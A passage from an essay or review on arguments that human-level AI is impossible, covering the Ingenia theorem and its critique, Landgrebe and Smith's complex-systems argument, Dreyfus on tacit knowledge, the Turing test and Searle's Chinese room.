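2. No program of length at most *k* is right with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 (and unrelated to the engineer's probability of success).

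For *n* = 100 and δ = 0.5, the limit in the second case is about 50.1%, barely better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which case holds. This is hard, even though perfect and useless programs are very different, because there are about 2^*k* programs to consider and failing to find a good one doesn't show that none exists. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

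The proof then proceeds by contradiction. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on a Perfect-vs-Chance problem by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and by setting *K* equal to *k*. The user would run the method several times, test each algorithm it returned on fresh examples, and keep the one with the best score. If a perfect program exists, the method should eventually find an algorithm that does clearly better than chance. If none exists, even the best score will be close to 50%. The user could therefore tell from the best score which case holds, and the whole procedure would be fast. Since Hirahara proved that no fast procedure can do this, Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

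Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but will behave quite differently in rigorous ones. They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception taken separately, because each has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers can't make the problem easier by building a mind in parts, since a fast way of making the parts and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible" without limiting the claim to the next few decades, as the paper does.

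The claim about decoys does not follow as directly as van Rooij and colleagues suggest. There are about 2 × 10^57 possible 40-character replies using only the 26 letters and the space, and almost all of them are gibberish. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in ten would do enormously better than random guessing, so it would easily pass the test for conversations of that length. The theorem concerns situations that grow more complex without limit, and van Rooij and colleagues do say that the problem is scaling up. To show that a particular system is a decoy at the tasks people give it, they need evidence from tests of that system.

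### The hardness of one problem

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic fault in the argument, which gives *D* two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the engineer's problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* can be any distribution that an efficient process can generate, because the learning method has to work on whatever data a Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains.

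The contradiction depends on this change of meaning. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. It would then not solve that problem, so Hirahara's result would not rule it out. According to Guerzhoy, the proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly that since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on the theory of learning.

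Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their *D* is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy considers this and replies that the restriction excludes far too little. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the result. A computer can quickly produce scrambled examples in which a learner may be unable to find the pattern, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. Much of what people do has an obvious structure. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and writers rarely produce random strings of letters.

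He supports the criticism with a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that a line of reasoning must be wrong because it would also prove something false. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and the proof concludes that no one can train a machine to label the photographs. That conclusion is false, because researchers trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

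Guerzhoy adds a simpler case to address the possible objection that ImageNet is a limited collection, while the theorem is about problems of unlimited size. In this case, the machine has to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is easy to learn for images of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition in a list. Satisfiability is a standard example of a problem with no known fast general method, but it is easy if each condition involves only two variables.

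Suppose a host is choosing among Ann, Ben and Carla. Ann or Ben must come. If Ann comes, Ben must come. If Ben comes, Carla must come. Ann and Carla cannot both come. If the host invites Ann, Ben and then Carla must come too, which breaks the last condition. So Ann stays at home, Ben and Carla have to come, and all four conditions hold. Each decision forces the next, so the host could deal with a thousand guests in much the same way.

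This method fails when each condition names three people. If Ann, Ben or Carla must come, leaving out Ann does not settle which of the other two to invite. The host may have to try both options, and each further choice like this can double the number of combinations to check.

A worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some problems of a certain kind, but it does not identify which ones. Satisfiability is intractable in general, for example, yet the first guest list has enough structure for the right method to exploit. Learning human behaviour could be similar, or it could be one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy does not claim to know which, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

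The same point undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty for real engineers. Perfect data and a free choice of methods make the task easier, but requiring the method to handle any pattern makes it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that the first effect is larger.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. This is too strong, because a hardness result can matter greatly in practice if it covers the problem people face. Banks, for example, protect their customers' data with encryption that relies on certain problems being hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

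### What a sound proof would need

To repair the proof, somebody would first have to define human behaviour mathematically because, as Guerzhoy points out, no one can prove a theorem about *D* without a rigorous description of it. The description would also have to cover situations of ever greater length, because intractability concerns how the amount of computation grows with length. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy finds that even the sceptical arguments he can state mathematically are far from proof, usually because the relevant cognitive science is not developed enough or because worst-case results do not cover the average case.

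The next step would be to show that this kind of behaviour is hard to learn. One suggestion is that people can carry out any algorithm, at least with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include some patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can go into the training data and make learning easier.

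If the data leave out the steps, the task may become hard for people as well as machines. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the resulting text without the key. When people work through a very complicated procedure by hand, a computer program for it probably already exists, and a machine could learn from that program.

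A sound proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learner better at finding some patterns than others. All learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, but a suitable bias can help greatly on a particular kind of problem. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 applied the same small filters across the whole picture, so it did not have to learn to detect edges separately in each part. Children also learn to behave like humans from limited and messy experience, with brains that evolution has adapted to the task. Engineers may never find a bias that suits human cognition as a whole, but Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved they can't.

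Even a proof that met these demands would apply only to machines that learn to imitate people from examples of their behaviour. It would not cover brain emulation, hand-designed programs, or systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Being human-like is also a different standard from being human-level. A chess program that finds moves no human would consider imitates human players poorly, though it is a very strong player. Under definitions of AGI that measure performance, a machine could reach human level while failing Dr Ingenia's test in many situations.

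Finally, the proof assumes that P and NP are different, which most experts believe but no one has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a host can easily check whether a finished guest list meets every condition, even if finding such a list would take years. If P and NP were the same, a computer could solve problems such as satisfiability quickly after all.

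Guerzhoy argues in his 2026 paper that anyone who thinks humans are purely physical has a special reason to be careful about such proofs. The Earth produced humans by a physical process. If P ≠ NP implies that producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP.

This objection is strong against the claim that creating human-level minds is intractable by any means, but weaker against the Ingenia theorem itself, because evolution did not work from recorded examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years, and nobody knows how much luck it needed. But a supporter of the theorem who relies on the difference in method can defend only the claim that people cannot create human-level AI by learning from human data, not the broader conclusion that they cannot create it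 at all.

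## The claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem was that nobody has described human behaviour precisely enough to prove that it is hard to learn. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody ever will, and for this reason they call human-level AI impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argued that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that mathematics cannot capture such systems in a form that a computer could run. The second edition (2025) kept this core argument, and their paper of October 2026 restates it in statistical terms. An older line of argument, which began with Hubert Dreyfus, starts from skill and common sense. People know a great deal that they cannot put into words, so programmers seem to have no way of putting it into a machine.

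### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A clock is a logic system, since an engineer can consider it apart from its surroundings and calculate what it will do. In a complex system the parts keep changing one another, energy constantly flows through, behaviour depends on context, and even the range of possible states does not stay fixed. The argument built on this distinction runs roughly as follows:

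1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that what happens along one path through time need not match the average over all possible paths.
3. Learning from past data is reliable only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case stays as likely as it was.
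4. Non-ergodic systems do not provide such a stable distribution, so nobody can learn an adequate model of human intelligence from data. Nobody can write one down as equations either.
5. A computer can only run models that somebody has written down or that a program has learned.

If all this is true, faster computers won't help, because they would have no adequate model to run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous and fairly critical review of the first edition, the book attributes the impossibility to "a priori reasons of mathematics" rather than a shortage of data or hardware.

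Landgrebe and Smith's category of complex systems is very wide, and in one passage it includes all organisms and "all of inanimate nature". That would cover the planets, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. So a system can be complex in this sense and still allow excellent models of the behaviour people care about. Whether intelligence is such a system has to be argued separately.

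### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The average score will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls a fair die 6,000 times or 6,000 people each roll a fair die once. Rolling dice is ergodic, because the average over time for one person matches the average over many people at one time.

The mathematical definition covers any system with a set of possible states, a probability for each region of states, and a rule *T* that moves the system forward one step without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region that *T* maps onto itself has a probability of either 0 or 1. Put less formally, the states do not divide into separate compartments, each of which traps the system for good. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state *x* of an ergodic system, and any measurable quantity *f* with a finite average,

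*(1/n) · [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows*

The left side is the average of *f* along one path through time, and *E[f]* is the average over all possible states. A process is non-ergodic with respect to *f* if the time average doesn't converge or converges to a value other than *E[f]*.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, depending on the flip of a fair coin. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round.

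Most players still lose. Someone who starts with $100 and plays two rounds is equally likely to end up with $225 (two wins), $90 (a win then a loss), $90 (a loss then a win) or $36 (two losses). These results average $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three of the four are losses. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so in the long run almost every player loses about 5% a round.

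After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few people with long winning streaks hold nearly all the money. An adviser who recommended the gamble because of the average would ruin almost every client.

### Why a non-ergodic process can still be learned

The player's wealth in this gamble is non-ergodic, but a short program can model it exactly. A player who starts with *W* and wins *k* of *n* rounds has *W* × 1.5^*k* × 0.6^(*n*−*k*), and the probability of *k* wins is the same as that of *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin. A learner who did not know the rules could infer them by watching a single player for a few hundred rounds, because the multiplier is as regular as the coin. It takes only two values, each about half the time.

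Landgrebe and Smith expect this reply. They say the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. But then the learner would fail because there are no recurrent patterns, and a non-ergodic system can still have them, as the gamble does. They would have to show that human behaviour and its surroundings lack the patterns that intelligence requires. Much of daily life looks regular enough. Unsupported cups fall, people who ask a question usually want an answer, and English speakers put "the" before the noun.

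The step from non-ergodicity to machine learning has a similar gap. During training, a program adjusts a function *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples,

*R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]*

where ℓ measures how far the program's answer *f(x)* is from the correct answer *y*. The developers hope that a small error on the examples means a small error in use. Standard learning theory supports this hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. A difference between the two is known as distribution shift, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that for human intelligence there will always be one. In the first edition, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they describe the source of the data as a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

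Distribution shift can occur without non-ergodicity. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) describes a system that a team at the University of Washington trained to tell huskies from wolves. It was right 90% of the time, but the team discovered that it was recognising the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The training photographs were unrepresentative, and the team could have fixed the problem by adding huskies in snow and wolves on grass.

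Shift can also do serious damage when the world really does change. Google's researchers once tracked influenza by counting searches that had correlated with past outbreaks. At first this was faster than waiting for doctors' reports, but in 2013 the model's estimate of flu-related doctor visits was twice that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fjelland explains that the model had probably picked up seasonal searches unrelated to flu, so it was partly detecting winter.

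So Landgrebe and Smith are right that good results on past data do not guarantee good results later. But their conclusion requires that every machine will fail, and a missing guarantee doesn't establish that. A driver has no guarantee of getting home safely but usually does. They also acknowledge that current models still succeed, though less often, on tests written after their training data ended. At the end of the paper they ask whether learning systems could stay reliable as the distribution keeps shifting, and say only that they "remain confident" that the answer is no.

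### How brains cope with novelty

Human brains also learn from a finite past. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours and has inherited some preparation from evolution, which was also shaped by past environments. If a changing world made learning from the past useless, neither people nor machines could cope with it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains need no such preparation, and that intelligence is the ability to cope without it. However, people who cope with a new situation have usually prepared for it in a more general way. A driver who comes across a sofa on the motorway may never have seen one there, but knows that sofas are solid, that hitting solid things at speed is dangerous and that the car behind needs time to brake. If brains cope by finding regularities like these, which still hold in the new situation, a machine might find them too. If brains cope in some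 other way, the limits of statistical learning don't explain why machines can't do the same.

Landgrebe and Smith could give a better defence, which is that the brain doesn't need a model of a complex system because it is itself a complex system, whereas a computer has only models. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, says that the best a machine could achieve would be like a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. The disagreement is then about whether a partial model could be good enough.

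### Whether a partial model could be enough

A weather forecast has to match the real weather, but an intelligent machine doesn't have to match any particular person. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows why this matters. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its starting state soon make a simulation differ from the real pendulum. The simulation still moves like a double pendulum. Similarly, a machine that could not predict what a particular person would say next might still say something just as sensible.

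Landgrebe and Smith would object that the comparison is too favourable to AI in one respect, because physicists have the equations for a double pendulum and nobody has them for a brain. There is good evidence that this missing knowledge matters. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but as Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023, researchers still could not model its behaviour. A complete map of the human brain's connections might therefore not be enough to build human-level AI by copying it.

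The argument is less of a warning to those who plan to build human-level AI without modelling the brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because intoxication or a disease that disturbs part of the brain impairs a person's thinking. But this only shows what human brains depend on, and another intelligent system might not need the same things. Astral Codex Ten also objects that the brain manages much more than intelligence, so it's unclear how many of its processes a machine would need. The book's own definition of AGI, which the review quotes, includes any AI that copes with the problems around us about as adequately as humans do, so a machine could meet it without resembling a brain.

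Engineers also make useful models of things for which they have no equations. Nobody has written down a complete theory of English, but training has produced language models that write it fluently. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these are computable partial models of a complex system and that their syntax is mostly correct. They doubt that the same approach extends to dialogue, where the speakers' intentions and the context keep shifting. Language is an important test for them because their book holds that mastering it is necessary and sufficient for AGI. Their reviewer thought in 2023 that language models had already dealt with syntax and were making progress on meaning, but that their use of language in context was still uncertain. That trend doesn't prove that machines will master dialogue, but it counts against a permanent limit on which parts of language they can model.

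The claim that AI will "never" rule the world also depends on a judgement about future mathematics. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." That may be a reasonable bet, but it does not prove that no such revolution will happen, and calculus itself was unknown until the 17th century.

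### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

The older argument is about knowledge that people use without being able to state it. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that such failures all occurred because computers could process only discrete, unambiguous pieces of information, while people relied on three abilities that he thought no digital computer could have.

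Fringe consciousness is a dim awareness of things that a person isn't attending to. Dreyfus's example is betting on horses. A bettor normally considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, but sometimes the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Because the list of facts that might matter is endless, a program that checked them all would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the deciding one. People somehow keep these possibilities in the background until one of them becomes important.

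People can also tell which facts in a problem are essential. A program could use a second program to pick out those facts, but the second program would need the same ability, and so on without end unless a programmer stepped in. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have needs. They often begin with a vague sense that something is wrong and find out what they wanted only when some action relieves it.

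The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which is made up of other words whose meanings depend on their own contexts. If a program had to settle each meaning before it could settle any other, it could never start. "Danger" in chess poses the same problem, because whether one piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the next move requires.

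Dreyfus therefore expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but to struggle with complex formal games such as chess. He expected them to make no progress in everyday activities that have no explicit rules, such as translating natural languages and recognising varied or distorted patterns.

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus argued that much human knowledge is tacit, a term from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Fjelland repeats Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride. Dreyfus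 and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow explicit rules, while experts mostly don't. When experts try to state rules for a programmer, they usually describe a less skilled way of doing the job.

### What trained networks changed

Dreyfus's objection that experts cannot state what they know applies only to programs that people write by hand. Nobody can list everything that distinguishes cats from dogs, but a neural network can learn the difference from labelled pictures. The board game Go is a harder case, because strong players often can't explain why a position is good except by saying it has "good shape". DeepMind's program AlphaGo trained on 150,000 games by competent players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, concedes that AlphaGo showed that "computers can handle tacit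 knowledge".

Dreyfus was right that human chess players rely on fringe consciousness, which early chess programs lacked, but a machine could win without anything like it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by using explicit criteria to evaluate enormous numbers of positions.

The circularity of meaning has also turned out to be manageable. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list based on the other words it has processed, so it doesn't have to settle one word's meaning before considering the rest. Dreyfus had suggested, following the mathematician Claude Shannon, that machines that could handle patterns and vague similarities would have to be entirely different from digital computers. He was largely right that hand-written rules would not be enough, but he was wrong that digital hardware could not run the alternative,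 since language models run on digital computers. Michael Sharkey of the University of Wisconsin-Platteville even complains that Dreyfus's philosophy leads to an "excessive receptivity" to neural networks.

The problem of relevance is only partly solved. If someone tells a current language model about the horse's allergy and the goldenrod beside the track, it can easily identify why these facts matter, even if no programmer has listed allergies as a factor in racing. That is more than Dreyfus expected. But the model might not find out about the goldenrod unless somebody mentioned it, and training does not ensure that it will keep looking for as long as it should and then stop. People also miss decisive facts, so this is a difference in reliability until someone shows that machines can't become as reliable as people.

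Dreyfus's point about needs still applies in full. Developers train a network toward a target they choose, such as predicting the next word or winning a game, and users then give it tasks. No current network has to discover what it wants by noticing hunger or unease. Whether human-level performance requires such needs, or a body, are separate questions.

### Bodies, causes and culture

Fjelland argues that human intelligence requires both a body and a culture. In his view, AlphaGo's tacit knowledge belongs to an idealised world of exact rules, whereas people act in a material and social world. His argument that this difference is decisive relies largely on causation.

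Fjelland argues that computers cannot handle causes because they cannot intervene in the world. If wet streets correlate with umbrellas, umbrellas also correlate with wet streets, and the correlation alone does not show whether either causes the other. To find out, someone has to change one and see what happens to the other. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow noticed that one water company's customers had 315 deaths per 10,000 households and another's had only 37. He suspected the water and had a pump closed.

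Some computers do intervene. A program intervenes when it shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and counts the sales, as does a robot that pushes a cup to see whether it tips over. Even AlphaGo learned partly by making moves and seeing whether they led to a win. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. Nearly everyone who knows that dirty water spreads cholera has read or heard it, not tested it themselves.

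Some of Fjelland's evidence is also out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for humanlike conversation five times, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It replied that the question was dumb, could not explain why, and eventually responded, "Why do I exist?" Mitsuku relied mainly on hand-written rules, and current language models answer such questions easily.

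Fjelland's better example is a thought experiment by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who suffer from nightmares, despair and a fear that people are watching and will hurt them, and they all keep getting worse. Then we learn that the office is in the concentration camp at Buchenwald. No amount of information about the patients' brain chemistry would have explained their condition as well as that one fact. The example convincingly shows that context matters, but the missing fact fits in one sentence, which a machine could be given as easily as a reader. Fjelland would answer that readers understand the sentence because they have lived among other people.

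Fjelland's conclusion is also conditional. He writes that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. If that is right, it rules out a program that only processes text, but not a robot that spends years living with people. Such a robot might be extremely difficult to build, but Fjelland gives no reason why it must be impossible.

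### Putting skill into a machine

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2027) tries to supply a reason for this claim. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. All five face what he calls the representation problem: a computer can process only what somebody has encoded in a physical form, and tacit knowledge resists encoding.

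One of Denning's examples is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to compile a database of common sense. After 40 years it held 25 million entries but still did not give programs enough background knowledge to make them experts. This is strong evidence against writing common sense down fact by fact, but weak evidence against learning it from examples, because Cyc's designers relied on people to state the facts.

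Denning also describes a virtuoso violinist who plays beautifully but can't tell a pupil how to do it. He adds that a robot imitating the violinist would have no idea how the music feels. This would matter to anyone who thinks human-level AI must have a humanlike mind, but it wouldn't stop the robot from playing well. Pupils learn to play without a complete description, by listening, copying, practising and correcting themselves, and a machine can do versions of all four.

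Two of Denning's own claims weaken the representation problem. He says tacit knowledge is embodied, which suggests that some physical arrangement in the violinist's body already holds it. He also says neural networks will develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand. If so, knowledge that nobody has put into words can exist inside a computer, as numbers adjusted during training. Even if this knowledge differs from ours, as Denning claims, it doesn't follow that a machine would perform worse.

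Landgrebe and Smith make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on encoding. They say that practical intelligence works unconsciously, and that nobody could ever provide the data to train a machine in it. Libraries do contain far more writing about cycling than recordings of the forces in a cyclist's muscles, but a child learns to cycle without those recordings, getting the data by wobbling and falling off. A robot could collect its own data in the same way. This may be slow and expensive, and robots may need far more falls than children do, but these are problems of cost and method.

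### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) bases its argument on affordances, the things that an object or situation allows an organism to do. A screwdriver affords turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, hold a window ajar or scrape mud off a boot, and someone may find another use for it tomorrow. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, and that an algorithm therefore can't deal with them. They conclude that only organisms can take advantage of new affordances, so true AGI is out of reach "in the current algorithmic frame of AI research".

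The list of uses plausibly has no end, but that doesn't mean an algorithm can't find new ones. Programs regularly produce results that nobody listed beforehand. A calculator can multiply two numbers that no one has ever multiplied, and a chess program can play well in positions that have never occurred.

A defender could reply that the rules of arithmetic and chess fix all the possibilities from the start, whereas nothing fixes the possible uses of a screwdriver. Jaeger (2023) makes this distinction by contrasting a small world, in which every problem is well defined, with a large one, in which an agent has to work out what the problem is.

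Language makes this reply less convincing. Any use that a person can explain can be described in words, and a program that produces text can in principle produce any description. The set of possible texts of up to, say, 1,000 characters is fixed and finite, even though nobody could list the good ideas in it. The program therefore has to pick out the few descriptions that would work and be worth trying. This may take very difficult judgement, but the impossibility of writing a complete list doesn't show that no program can exercise that judgement.

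Jaeger now emphasises judgement too. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a July episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he says that a fundamental difference between organisms and AI is the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This is close to Dreyfus's point about needs. Unlike an animal, which may starve if it fails to notice what matters, a program loses nothing by working on a pointless problem.

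For much cognitive work the difference might not matter, because employees also solve problems that someone else has chosen. It matters more for a scientist deciding what to investigate or a parent wondering why a child has gone quiet. A machine could learn from human examples which problems people consider important, and might then choose well without caring about any of them. Jaeger's argument requires this learned judgement to fail in situations unlike the examples. It might, but people can find out how often and how badly only by testing machines.

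## Whether a machine must understand or be conscious

Tests show only what a machine does, so someone could accept that a machine passes every test and still deny that it understands or experiences anything. This matters for human-level AI only if understanding or consciousness affects performance.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a computer took the man's place. In the version most people know, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person.

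Typing hides the players' voices and looks, so the game tests intellect rather than physical traits. The interrogator can ask about anything. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but a slow, wrong answer would help a computer pass as human, because quick and perfect arithmetic would give it away.

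Turing acknowledged that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if some machine can play the game well. Failure would therefore be only weak evidence against a machine, though success would count in its favour.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Even if they do, a five-minute typed conversation can't test some cognitive abilities, such as remembering something for weeks.

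### The Chinese room

Searle objected that a machine could pass any such test and understand nothing. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A human reader who was asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's program could give answers of this kind. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI", in contrast to "weak AI", the view that the computer is only a useful tool for studying the mind.

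Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested strong AI by imagining himself in the computer's place:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by shape alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back.
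4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about restaurants, say), the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about English stories, and his answers in the two languages look equally good from outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either. He concludes that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. A program has syntax, which concerns the forms of symbols, but no semantics, which concerns their meaning.

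Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards human beings as machines that do. He expects that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. Something made of other materials might also think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He claims that running the right program can't be enough by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role defines it, whatever material plays that role.

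### The systems and robot replies

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objected that a stomach can be described as processing information, so the reply would imply that stomachs understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sums up this consequence in his phrase "mind is everywhere".

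The memorising answer is not conclusive, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a car's wheel is round but the car isn't. Similarly, a system running inside the man might understand Chinese without his knowing it. Searle replied that such a system would know only that one squiggle follows another, which his critics deny. He accused them of assuming, without argument, that the system must understand.

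Imagination is a poor guide here because nobody could carry out a modern program by hand, as Searle describes. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one short word, so a man doing one every second would need more than 6,000 years to produce that word.

Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motorized limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this reply with theories that words refer to things through causal links with them. "Hamburger" would mean hamburgers to the robot because it had seen and handled some. Searle took this as a concession that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and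 still understands nothing. As with the room, a critic can answer that the robot might understand even if the man inside it doesn't.

Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion that a program could simulate every nerve connection in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man turning valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until Chinese answers came out. In his view, neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together would understand Chinese.

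### The octopus and the bear

Searle assumes that the machine answers as well as a person. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubt that a system trained only on text could. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to communicate, and they define understanding *e* as working out *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", *i* is the speaker's wish to have a particular window opened. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system cannot learn what speakers use them to communicate from text alone, however much it has.

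In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

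The example updates what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

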